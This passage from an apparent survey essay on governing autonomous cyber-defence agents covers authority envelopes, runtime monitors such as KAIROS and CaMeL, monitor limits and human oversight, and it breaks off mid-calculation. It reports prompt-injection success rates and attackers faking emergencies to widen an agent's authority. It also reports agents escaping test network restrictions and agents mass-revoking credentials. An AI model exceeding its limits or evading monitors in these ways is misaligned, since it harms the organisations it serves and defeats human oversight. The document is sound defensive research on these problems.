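Here *A* is the set of asset classes, *T* the set of time windows, *D* the set of data-sensitivity levels and *P* the set of responses. The product *A* × *T* × *D* × *P* contains every combination of one item from each set, and the envelope is the set of combinations the owner allows. With 4 asset classes, 4 time windows, 3 data-sensitivity levels and 7 responses, there are 4 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 336 combinations. The owner might allow an agent to isolate a test machine holding public data during normal supervised hours, but not during a migration.

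Kang and colleagues give an example of an envelope that a company might declare.

| Dimension | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines not in live use, identities confined to a test area | Live administrative roles, services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved periods of low change | Maintenance, migration, deployment, change freezes |
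| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow down traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy for several customers at once |

The agent can adapt freely within these limits. It can investigate in an order nobody scripted, revise its diagnosis and choose among the permitted responses. It can still isolate the wrong test machine, because the limits restrict the damage a bad decision can do but don't improve the decision itself.

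A fixed envelope of this kind would keep the agent away from the systems that matter most, even during an obvious attack. Kang and colleagues therefore add a context predicate, Φ(ω, *c*), which determines whether to allow an action ω in the observable circumstances *c*. The circumstances might include the severity of the incident and the freshness of an attestation, a verifiable statement about a system's state. In their example, a severe ransomware warning together with a fresh attestation temporarily lets the agent isolate a live server that the fixed envelope protects. The notation does not quite fit the example, because Φ formally applies to actions already in the envelope and so could only narrow the agent's authority. Kang and colleagues clearly also mean it to widen that authority.

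An envelope also lets an auditor check an action without understanding the agent's reasoning, by seeing whether the combination of asset, time, data and response was on the list. Kojukhov and Bovshover's judgement function allows no check this simple, because the system's confidence at that moment set the limit. An owner could combine the two designs by running the judgement function inside a declared envelope, where it would determine when authority is used but could not extend it.

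### How much the agent may do unsupervised

Besides the envelope, Kang and colleagues define four control states, which describe how the agent is operating, and three tiers of obligation, which determine what its owner must have in place.

| Control state | What the agent may do | Tier and obligations |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₀, advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | Tier 1: ordinary AI governance |
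| *s*₁, reversible automated | Take actions it can undo within a set time, such as quarantining one machine | Tier 2: risk assessment, override, logging, rollback and controlled updates |
| *s*₂, high-impact automated | Take serious actions that people authorised beforehand and must review afterwards | Tier 3: the full set of safeguards, plus independent validation, proof of financial responsibility and reporting to a registry |
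| *s*₃, halt | Almost nothing, since its authority drops to a minimum | No separate tier |

Alarms, overrides and failed updates can move the agent from one state to another. A qualified operator must be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels.

The framework treats human oversight as a quantity to measure. For each state *s* and time *t*,

*P*<sub>int</sub>(*s*, *t*) = Pr[a qualified person overrides the agent within the time limit | *s*, *t*].

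An owner can estimate the probability that staff will override the agent in time from drills and from records of how quickly staff acknowledge alarms. If staff succeed in 38 of 40 daytime drills but only 24 of 40 drills at three in the morning, the estimates are 0.95 for the day and 0.6 for the night, and the owner has a reason to give the agent less authority at night. Drills can still overstate how often busy staff will succeed during a real attack.

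The full set of safeguards for tier 3 is what Kang and colleagues call a "mitigation safe harbor". It has seven conditions:

- a written envelope with a list of forbidden actions;
- provision for timely human review;
- independent testing within the envelope;
- logs that reveal tampering;
- prompt safety updates;
- regular rehearsals of override and rollback;
- incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

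Despite the name, meeting the conditions gives no legal immunity. It provides evidence that the owner took due care.

### Scoring accountability

After an incident, an investigator can combine the envelope, the chance of override and the safe harbor in one formula:

*L* = α · 1[action outside the ODD] + β · (1 − *P*<sub>int</sub>) + γ · 1[safe harbor violated].

Each 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A regulator or sector would choose the weights α, β and γ, which are zero or more. A higher *L* means that more accountability falls on the organisation that deployed the agent. Kang and colleagues stress that *L* structures an investigation and does not calculate damages. They give no values for the weights, so the calculations below use illustrative values of α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, which make *L* range from 0 to 1.

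In the approved migration case, the agent mistakenly isolated a critical server and froze the service's account. The declared envelope contained no information about the migration window. Without that information, the agent should have advised containment instead of carrying it out automatically, so its action was outside the envelope and the first term is 0.5. Human override passed its check, which requires 95% of overrides to arrive within the time limit, so *P*<sub>int</sub> is about 0.95 and the second term is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. If the safe harbor held, *L* = 0.515.

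Kang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the deploying organisation, which had not given the agent its calendar of changes. They also fault the supplier for not testing how the agent coped with changing data. They would return the agent to an advisory role whenever it lacks information about planned changes, and require two independent signs of ransomware before containment. If the signs really were independent and each gave a false alarm 5% of the time, both would do so together only 0.25% of the time. But a bulk migration may well set off both at once, so the first remedy looks more reliable than the second.

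In the second scenario, the mass lockout, clocks drifted after maintenance. Staff logged in with one-time codes that their devices calculate from the current time, so the drift made valid logins fail, and an agent responded by revoking everyone's credentials. It called for a person only afterwards. The drifting clocks put the case outside the envelope, which again makes the first term 0.5. Nobody had a chance to intervene before the agent acted, so we can take *P*<sub>int</sub> as 0. The second term is then 0.3, and *L* = 0.8.

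Kang and colleagues mention only the first two terms as positive here. But timely human review is one of the seven safe-harbor conditions, and this deployment seems not to have met it. If investigators agreed, the third term would add 0.2, bringing *L* to its maximum of 1. Investigators would also find that nobody had told the agent about the maintenance, tested it with drifting clocks or capped the number of accounts it could affect. Kang and colleagues would take mass revocation away from the agent and require both the supervisor of the operations centre and the owner of the identity system to approve any tier 3 action on identities.

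With α = 0.2, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2, the mistaken isolation would score 0.23 and the lockout at least 0.8. The lockout would score at least as high as the isolation under any weights, because it is no better on any term, but the size of the gap depends on the weights. The formula also ignores how much harm the agent did and how much the envelope allowed. If the organisation had written mass revocation during maintenance into its envelope and kept a quick override, the same lockout would score close to zero unless an investigator found a failure in the safe harbor. Independent testing is the main protection against an owner who lowers the score by permitting more.

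The scenarios also show how hard it is to classify actions. Kang and colleagues put the mistaken isolation in tier 2, as a reversible action. But the agent froze a service's account on a critical system, which is their own example of a high-impact action that belongs in tier 3. Tier 3 has stricter conditions, under which the override that passed its check might have failed. Busy security teams will also classify actions inconsistently if even the framework's inventors can place the same action in either tier.

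Kang and colleagues worked through both scenarios on paper, so the passes and failures follow from their assumptions. They say the thresholds and weights still need to be calibrated with data from real deployments. In both scenarios, the agent acted outside its envelope and nothing stopped it. A declared limit needs a separate monitor to enforce it, and such monitors also have limitations.

### Choosing what goes inside

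*SecODD* provides a way to write down an envelope but only general guidance on what to put in it. The NCSC's five factors for judging a defensive action, which Martin lists as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, can help with that choice. Quarantining one office laptop does well on all five because it affects one person, the harm is small, the machine is not critical, the result is easy to foresee and a technician can reconnect it. Revoking every credential does badly on at least the first three, and undoing it may take days if thousands of people must prove who they are.

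The two frameworks overlap only partly. Criticality corresponds to *SecODD*'s asset classes, and reversibility to the line between its second and third tiers. None of the envelope's four dimensions covers predictability, which matters a great deal with an adaptive agent. The same firewall change may be predictable on a small office network and unpredictable on an old hospital network that nobody has fully mapped. According to ITPro, the lowest-risk actions under the NCSC's framework are often those that advise a person. An owner who applied that framework strictly might therefore end up with an envelope that allows little except advice.

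An owner can sometimes make an action safer and then let the agent take it. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* suggests letting an agent disable unused firewall rules instead of deleting them, because it can switch a disabled rule back on. The guide sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and sets a level of autonomy for each. An agent might read mailboxes on its own but need approval to delete each message. The guide also recommends an expiry date for each grant of authority, after which the agent goes back to asking for approval until a named person renews the grant. Permissions that nobody reviews tend to remain in place long after the project that needed them has finished.

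Official advice has moved in the same direction. The NCSC and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States want organisations to restrict what agents can access, what they can do and when, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. These restrictions are nearly the same as the dimensions of *SecODD*. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) would require human approval for high-impact actions and let an agent's autonomy grow only as confidence in it matures. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) adds explicit thresholds at which an agent must hand over to a person.

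The idea of setting bounds in advance predates this advice. CSET's *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, which condenses the 2023 report *Autonomous Cyber Defence* by Lohn, Knack and colleagues, notes that experts differ over which tasks defensive agents should have and within what operational boundaries they should work. Anna Knack and Ant Burke, two of the report's four authors, have proposed authorisation boundaries, which limit what such agents may do on their own authority. *SecODD* can be read as one way of making such a boundary precise enough for a computer to check.

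### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Because an envelope classifies actions one at a time, an agent can achieve a forbidden result through a series of permitted actions. For example, an agent that may not revoke all credentials at once but may disable any single account can lock everyone out by disabling the accounts one after another. It could do this without malice if it saw signs of theft on each account in turn.

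A cap on the total number of accounts the agent can disable deals with this case. Suppose a company has 5,000 accounts and lets the agent disable at most 20 an hour. Locking everyone out would take 250 hours, more than ten days, and somebody would notice on the first morning. Kang and colleagues found that the lack of such a cap was one of the faults in the mass lockout. However, a cap also slows the agent's response to a real attack. An intruder who holds 300 stolen accounts would keep some of them for 15 hours unless a person stepped in.

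Other combinations of actions can be harmful regardless of numbers. If two servers back each other up, isolating one is harmless but isolating both takes the service down. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, since an agent with 100 permitted actions has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three, even ignoring order. The owner instead has to state a rule about the result, such as that at least one of the two servers must stay connected. To apply the rule, the monitor needs a record of what the agent has already done and a map of which systems depend on which. Many organisations lack a reliable map. The rule is harder to enforce when several agents share a network, because their combined actions can break it even if each agent stays within its own limits.

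### Faking the context

The context predicate lets an agent do more in an emergency, so an attacker may benefit from faking one. For example, an intruder might be able to take a live server offline just by renaming enough files to resemble a ransomware attack, which could prompt the defending agent to isolate the server.

Attackers have already obtained extra authority from agents in comparable ways. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes an attack in May on Bankr, an assistant that carries out transactions from a digital wallet on command. The attacker sent the wallet a digital token that activated elevated permissions, and stole about $175,000. In another case, an agent working for a pro-Chinese group was told falsely that its target had authorised a security test. The agent accepted the claim, which it had no independent way to check, and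 went on to collect credentials across the network.

The usual remedy is to let only trustworthy signals widen the agent's limits. A digitally signed attestation is much harder to fake than a burst of renamed files. But it shows only that a system is in a certain state, not that the renaming is an attack, and an attacker can still supply the evidence for that. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* more cautiously recommends requiring approval for costly or hard-to-undo actions whenever an agent reads untrusted material. In a security operations centre, this rule would cover much of the work, since attackers can write to many of the logs that defensive agents must read.

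Attackers can exploit a rule that narrows the envelope on any doubt, even if widening it requires strong proof. Kang and colleagues use a similar rule when they restrict the agent to giving advice, or halt it, whenever a maintenance flag is active. An attacker who can set that flag could switch off automatic defence before starting an attack. The calendar of planned changes therefore becomes a target for attackers. An owner can require two people to approve each entry and have the agent alert someone whenever its authority changes in either direction. These measures make it harder to widen or narrow the agent's authority fraudulently, but the envelope is still only as secure as the systems that supply its context.

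Kojukhov and Bovshover's design is more exposed to such deception because nearly all the evidence it uses affects its authority. With a declared envelope, the owner can at least identify and protect the few signals that affect authority.

### Attacks that nobody foresaw

People set an agent's limits with known attacks in mind. *Earned autonomy*, a self-published paper, argues that authorising responses in advance works for known threats but does not establish when a machine may act against a new and fast-moving attack. On this view, the agent lacks authority to respond to such attacks, where its ability to adapt would be most useful.

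The objection is weaker than it first appears, because *SecODD* defines its envelope by assets, times, data and responses, not by attacks. An agent that finds a new piece of malware on a test machine may isolate that machine just as it would for an old one. Many new attacks call for familiar responses, and disconnecting a machine from the network works against a wide range of intruders, however they got in. The agent adapts by recognising that something is wrong and finding out where, and the envelope leaves it free to do so.

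The difficulty returns when a new attack reaches something that the envelope does not allow the agent to act on. The example envelope excludes live administrative roles and customer services, which a capable intruder wants to reach, and maintenance periods, which an intruder can wait for. The context predicate could widen the agent's authority, but it depends on signals such as a severe ransomware warning, and an unfamiliar attack may not trigger any. Kojukhov and Bovshover's system has a similar problem, because a new attack is likely to produce uncertain and conflicting evidence, and the judgement function then defers or escalates.

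*Earned autonomy* would require an agent to demonstrate competence before it receives authority. This suits recurring work, since a centre can count how often its agent correctly isolates laptops. But a good record against known attacks is weak evidence about new ones, and there may be no second chance with an action such as mass revocation. Testing the agent on simulated attacks it has never seen would provide better evidence, as long as the simulations resemble future attacks.

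### When waiting does more harm than a mistake

Any limit that refers a decision to a person adds delay, and Help Net Security describes intrusions that go from a first foothold to data theft in minutes. A security centre that refers every serious action to an analyst may avoid embarrassing mistakes but respond too late to prevent the theft.

A simple calculation shows when an agent should act at once. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *W* the cost of waiting for a person if it is, and *M* the cost of acting by mistake if it is not. Assume that prompt action prevents the whole of *W*. Acting has the lower expected cost when *p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *M*, which is the same as

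*p* > *M* / (*M* + *W*).

Suppose an hour's delay during a real ransomware attack costs £950,000 and wrongly isolating the server costs £50,000. The agent should act if *p* is above 5%. If only one such alert in fifty is real, *p* is 2% and the agent should wait. Now suppose the centre has rehearsed its rollback and can reconnect the server so quickly that a mistake costs only £5,000. The threshold falls to about 0.5%, and the agent should isolate the server even though 49 alerts in 50 are false. An owner who improves rollback can therefore justify a wider envelope without improving the agent.

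This is a good argument for authorising reversible containment in advance, and it fits *SecODD*'s second tier. It gives less support to drastic actions. If mistaken mass revocation costs £2 million and an hour's delay still costs £950,000, the agent should act only when *p* is above about 68%. The centre may also have a milder option. If slowing logins would cut the cost of the delay by four fifths, to £190,000, the threshold for mass revocation rises to about 91%, and it makes sense to slow the logins and call someone.

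These figures are invented, and a real centre would struggle to estimate its own. It can estimate the cost of an outage from past incidents, but it may never have suffered the relevant kind of attack, and defenders often cannot tell afterwards whether an action prevented anything. Attackers can also change *p* by flooding the centre with false alerts or making a real attack look routine. The calculation is most useful when the answer is clear, as with a laptop that a technician can reconnect in minutes. It is least useful when an intruder has stolen administrator credentials, because milder measures may fail, a mistake would lock out the whole organisation, and the centre has a few minutes to work out whether *p* is 40% or 90%.

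## Enforcement: what a monitor outside the agent can guarantee

An authority envelope such as *SecODD*'s restrains an agent only if something enforces it. The easiest method is to write the limits into the agent's instructions, for example "never isolate a live server without approval". Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that such an instruction makes the forbidden action less likely but cannot prevent it. The agent may misread the instruction, or obey a contrary one that an attacker has hidden in a log or web page (prompt injection). If the agent's account has no permission to isolate live servers, the attempt fails whatever the agent has decided.

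Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, tested a monitor of the same name, which sits outside the agent, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks with 629 attempts at prompt injection. Against an agent running GPT-4.1, 47.0% of the attacks succeeded with no defence, 44.6% when the user's instructions were repeated after the untrusted text, and 2.7% with the monitor. Newer models resist such attacks much better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, recorded no successes in 949 attempts against undefended teams of agents running GPT-5.5. They warn that this does not mean the models are immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

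### What happens to a single action

Suppose an agent in a security operations centre decides to isolate a server. A monitor handles the decision in five steps.

1. The agent's language model produces a request that names the tool and the target, such as "isolate server 14".
2. The request goes to the monitor, because the agent has no direct access to the network controls.
3. The monitor gathers the facts its policy depends on, such as the type of server, the time and the agent's earlier actions.
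4. It compares the request with the policy. It may allow the request, block it, replace it with a milder action such as slowing the server's traffic, or hold it until someone decides.
5. It records the decision and reports the result to the agent, which can then look for another permitted response.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, applies the principles of operating-system security to this arrangement. The monitor must check every action that matters, and the agent must be unable to alter it. The model counts as untrusted. The guarantee is then the same whether a forbidden request comes from an attacker's deception, a mistake or a bad objective.

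It is hard to check every action an agent takes. In 2026, the network restrictions in OpenAI's internal tests did not fully cover a shared service, so agents got past them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KAIROS runs the whole agent in a virtual machine and checks whatever leaves it. Tool calls, typed commands and programs the agent wrote itself all reach the same checkpoint in the form of file or network operations. The checkpoint adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a network request, so a monitor that applies fixed rules does not have to slow the response to a fast intruder.

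A monitor can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping all the agents when this happens instead of letting them act unchecked. A security centre that follows this advice needs a spare monitor, or it will lose its automatic defence whenever the monitor fails.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it just before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor cannot see the future, or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, rules whose violation happens at a definite point in a single run. Let *P* be the set of runs that comply with a rule, σ a run, and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. *P* is a safety property if, for every σ that is not in *P*,

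there is an *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ.

In other words, once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.

| Rule | Can a halting monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never revoke every credential | Yes | The last revocation is a definite violation |
| Never send a message after reading a confidential file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the agent has read one |
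| Eventually restore service | No | An unfinished run can always still comply |
| Restore service within an hour | No | Halting the agent does not stop the clock |
| Status messages reveal nothing about infections | No | The answer depends on several runs |

Changing the deadline from an hour to, say, 50 of the agent's own actions makes the fourth rule enforceable. But the monitor enforces it by halting the agent before it exceeds the limit, which leaves the server disconnected.

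The last rule fails for a different reason. The message "all services normal" shows whether the network is infected if the agent sends it only when the network is clean, but not if the agent always sends it. To tell which, an observer must compare runs with and without an infection. Computer scientists call rules about whole sets of runs hyperproperties. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all outside messages once the agent has read the list of infected machines, but this would also block a legitimate warning to a supplier.

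An agent that never acts complies with every rule a halting monitor can enforce. Inaction matters little when an agent books travel, since the user can try again, but in cyber defence it can cause harm. Halting an agent halfway through containing an intruder breaks no safety property, yet it may leave the network worse off than if the agent had finished.

### Altering actions instead of halting the agent

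Later theorists described more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can suppress an action or insert one that the agent did not request. They can also hold an action back and release it later, which lets them enforce some rules that are not safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. An edit automaton holds each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releases both. A monitor that must allow or block each payment immediately cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot recall a payment it has let through, and blocking would also stop payments that would have been confirmed.

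The same method could technically enforce "every isolated server is eventually reconnected" by delaying the agent's isolation command until the agent asked to reconnect the server. But the server would stay on the network until then, so the isolation would protect nothing. A more useful monitor would let the agent isolate the server immediately and reconnect it after an hour, at the risk of letting ransomware back onto the network.

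KAIROS holds actions that its rules neither forbid nor clearly permit. It applies file changes to a copy and delays outgoing requests while the agent carries on, then commits or discards them once it has more evidence. When there was no attack, the agent completed 42.7% of the AgentDojo tasks under a strict version that refused every doubtful action. It completed 85.1% under the version that held those actions and used a language model to judge them, about the same as the 82.7% it completed with no defense. Attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against both versions.

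Holding worked less well on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent works out what to do as it goes. Later steps often depended on held ones, so KAIROS completed 37.1% of these tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. Incident response is similarly open-ended, and its most urgent actions are useful only if they take effect immediately.

### Checking an agent before it runs

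Proving before deployment that an agent will never do anything forbidden would be safer, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a general method. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

To see why, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever revoke every credential. For any program *X* that cannot touch credentials, we could write a new program that runs *X* and then revokes every credential. The new program revokes them only if *X* finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but an agent that can write and run code has too many possible states for anyone to check them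 all.

A monitor has the much easier task of deciding whether the policy permits a particular request after a particular history. It can do this however complicated the agent is, provided the policy is simple enough to compute. Policies can also become too complicated to analyse. Ray shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a policy is trivial if its rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. An algorithm can always tell for a simpler class of policies, which includes spending caps and revoked permissions.

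Rice's theorem also does not rule out checking restricted programs before they run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write its plan in a limited form of Python before it uses any tool. The software turns the plan into a finite diagram of steps and branches, and a model checker searches every path through the diagram for violations. If it finds one, the software sends the offending path to the agent and prompts it for a new plan.

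This can catch violations that a halting monitor cannot, because the checker also examines the steps still to come. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security operations centre, including that the agent must obtain approval before isolating a machine and must eventually resolve or escalate every ticket. They also wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking one rule. Their checker caught all seven, while a simple monitor of individual tool calls caught one. They chose the rules to show what such monitors miss, so the result does not measure how often real plans go wrong.

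The method may reject a safe plan because it treats a loop as if it might run any number of times. It also leaves checks that depend on facts that emerge later, such as who can read a shared file, to a runtime monitor. A plan that includes reconnecting the server passes the check even if the reconnection later fails.

### CaMeL and the price of a fixed plan

The plans that Nikolaou and colleagues check come from CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025 to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the material the agent will read, and writes the whole plan as a program. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the plan needs, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks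 those labels against a policy before each tool call.

Suppose an analyst asks the agent to send the duty officer a summary of the latest alert. The planning model writes the steps before either model has read the alert, so a hidden instruction in the alert may distort the summary but cannot add a step that revokes credentials. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the design guarantees the agent takes only planned steps, but that false data can still influence which planned branch it follows.

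The protection is strong, but so far it has kept agents from completing many tasks. In Hempel and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1, CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks to 0.2%, but completed only 38.0% of tasks when there was no attack, less than half the undefended agent's share. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL and that it completed 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw's own, less rigid design completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its data policies switched on. The paper's own system completed about twice that share by letting a programmer approve particular untrusted data for a particular purpose. Hempel and colleagues' figure probably understates how many tasks CaMeL would complete in a staffed office, because nobody in their test was available to approve the actions that the policy blocked.

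Turning off CaMeL's data policies removes only part of the loss in task success. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on tasks about industrial equipment with the policies off, and CaMeL still reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, though by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the plan was fixed before the data was read. Sometimes the need for another step becomes clear only from a tool's output, and CaMeL cannot take a step that was not in the plan. Investigating an incident consists largely of such steps, so CaMeL prevents some of the adaptation that defenders want from an agent.

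A planner can compensate by preparing for more eventualities. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents' plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance. The method relies on screens being fairly predictable. Cookie banners, for instance, appear on most websites, but an intruder trying to surprise the defenders is much less predictable.

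Enforcement sometimes improves task completion. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which blocking an action raised task success because the action would have silently corrupted data and made the task impossible to finish. KAIROS raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack from 59.8% to 69.5%, since undefended agents often abandoned the user's task to follow the attacker. The effect of enforcement on task completion therefore depends on the design. CaMeL's fixed plan gives a firm guarantee but sacrifices many completed tasks, while KAIROS sacrifices few on AgentDojo but relies on a language model's judgement for doubtful actions.

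CaMeL's guarantee also does not automatically extend to a team of agents, which matters for designs like Kojukhov and Bovshover's. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a team could be vulnerable even when CaMeL protected every member, because data lost its "untrusted" label when one agent passed it to another. Preserving the labels eliminated the few attacks that still succeeded but lowered task success on the equipment benchmark by another 3.2 points.

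### When a language model writes or judges the policy

Writing a policy for every task by hand is laborious, and an adaptive agent's tasks keep changing. A second language model could write the policy or judge each request, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that this produces "unpredictably probabilistic reference monitors". Engineers can check an ordinary monitor against an exact specification, but no such specification exists for which actions a language model should allow given what has happened so far. An attacker can try to deceive the judge as well as the agent.

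The paper instead proposes translating written instructions into a formal policy, proving that the translation is faithful, and leaving enforcement to simple software. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to prove that the translation is faithful. A word such as "sensitive" has no exact meaning until someone defines it, and any automatic test of whether a formal rule matches an English sentence will sometimes be wrong.

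Some rules will therefore need a fallible judge. Suppose one misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests. If an agent makes 10,000 requests a month and 20 of them are violations, the judge will let through one violation on average and block about 200 legitimate requests. The owner can make the judge stricter or more lenient, but Ray proves that the information available to it limits how far both error rates can fall together. Error rates measured on old records may also mislead, because an agent changes what it tries next after a refusal.

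KAIROS limits the damage the judge can do by giving it little authority. When there was no attack, fixed rules released 83% of the agent's actions, and the judge decided the rest, wrongly refusing one. The judge cannot release anything the rules forbid, so if an owner forbade mass revocation, no error by the judge would let it through. An attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. That attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked, and one that knew more about the judge might do better.

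### Policies on paths and behavioural contracts

Like an envelope, ordinary permissions consider one action at a time, so an agent that may both read a database and send email has all it needs to leak the database. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy *j* as a function of everything the agent has done so far:

π<sub>*j*</sub>(*A*, *P*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

Here *A* is the agent, *P*<sub>*i*</sub> its first *i* steps, *s*\* the step it proposes, and Σ a record shared among all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step breaks the policy. The monitor combines the results as

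*v*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 − ∏<sub>*j*</sub>(1 − π<sub>*j*</sub>),

and lets the step pass, pauses it for guidance or approval, or blocks it, depending on *v*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Suppose an agent that has read data of sensitivity 2 on a scale of 4 wants to send an email outside the company. A policy against leaks returns 2/4 = 0.5. Another policy returns 0.2 because the agent has used 20 of its 100 permitted steps. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6, so the email would need approval if the owner required it for scores above 0.5. If the agent had read nothing sensitive, the same email would score 0.2 and pass.

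The formula treats the policies as independent, so two policies that react to the same fact count it twice. Small scores also add up, so twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, which could block an action that none of them would block alone. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and in the commercial system they describe, the scores indicate severity and are not yet measured probabilities. Once the owner fixes the thresholds, each decision to block depends only on the past, so path policies remain within Schneider's limits. *SARC* (2026) would add an escalation queue that accounts for how long each action remains reversible.

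Behavioural contracts attach conditions to particular tools or tasks. In *Soteria* (2026), each tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results, and further rules cover the whole run. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking it up. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines contracts for whole tasks, specifying the preconditions, the request, the acceptable outcomes, the grading method and the limits. Because any acceptable outcome counts, including a justified escalation, the agent is free to find its own route. *Agent Contracts* (2026) adds budgets for time and resources.

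The guarantees differ in strength. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that a run that has complied so far will still comply after any tool call the paper's system issues. The Agent Behavioral Contracts framework limits how far an agent's behaviour may drift and offers statistical guarantees, according to *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). A statistical guarantee may be enough for the tone of a report, but it is much less reassuring for an action that an organisation cannot allow even once.

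### Harm from permitted actions

A monitor enforces the policy as written. A monitor that perfectly enforces the rule "never revoke every credential" will still let an agent revoke 4,999 of a company's 5,000 credentials. In the approved migration example, a monitor would let the agent isolate the server under any policy that didn't mention migrations.

Schneider had already noted that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "sending" covers every way a message can leave. KAIROS covers them all by monitoring the boundary of the virtual machine, but it detects only files and network requests there and cannot always determine their purpose. A monitor at the agent's tools can identify a request as "cancel this booking", but misses anything the agent does without those tools. Hempel and colleagues consider the two kinds of monitor complementary.

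A monitor that sees and understands every action may still miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that most systems verify the safety of single actions and that none reliably verifies whole tasks at scale. Path policies and caps help when someone has foreseen the dangerous combination. Kaptein and colleagues accept that the steps in a series could each score low and still add up to a forbidden result. They suggest simulating the agent's next few steps before allowing the current one, but the monitor would then depend again on a model's fallible predictions.

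Nobody knows how well current monitors would handle such cases. According to Hempel and colleagues, no existing benchmark builds an attack out of individually legitimate steps, so the low attack rates measured for KAIROS and CaMeL provide little evidence about this kind of harm.

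## Human intervention when agents act faster than people

When a monitor cannot determine whether an action is safe, it can hold the action until a person decides. This helps only if that person understands the case, can change the outcome and answers in time. An agent in a security operations centre may attempt hundreds of actions an hour, so the number of staff limits how many the monitor can hold for review. Experiments suggest that people who must approve many requests soon stop checking them closely.

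### Before, during or after the action

| Form of oversight | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | How much time there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | What the action will affect, why the agent proposes it, and facts the agent may lack | Refuse the action or change it | Until the delay does more harm than a mistake would |
| Supervision with a power to interrupt | What the agent is doing, what it plans next and what normal behaviour looks like | Halt the agent partway and leave the network in a safe state | From the first sign of trouble until the harm occurs |
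| Review afterwards | What the agent did and what happened as a result | Reverse the action and change the agent's limits | Until the harm becomes permanent or the agent repeats the mistake |

Bulk renaming of files on a server could be a ransomware attack or a planned migration. An approver who knows about the migration can prevent the agent from isolating the server by mistake, but if the attack is real, the ransomware keeps encrypting files while the agent waits for approval. A supervisor lets the isolation go ahead and may stop the agent before it also freezes the service's account. A reviewer can reconnect the server an hour later, which is soon enough to correct a mistaken isolation, but can't restore a file if the agent has deleted the only copy.

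Of the ways people can intervene, approving an agent's steps requires the most knowledge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that an approver has to judge each step as an expert would while keeping in mind the agent's goal, plan, current state and all its previous actions. They think current interfaces give people little help with this. Supervisors can read less, but they have to know when to check the agent's work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) points out that tools letting users step in at any time give them no guidance on when to do so.

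### How many reviewers an agent needs

Suppose the agents in a centre attempt 600 actions an hour, the monitor escalates 5% of them, and an analyst needs four minutes for each. The work comes to

600 × 0.05 × 4 = 120 minutes per hour,

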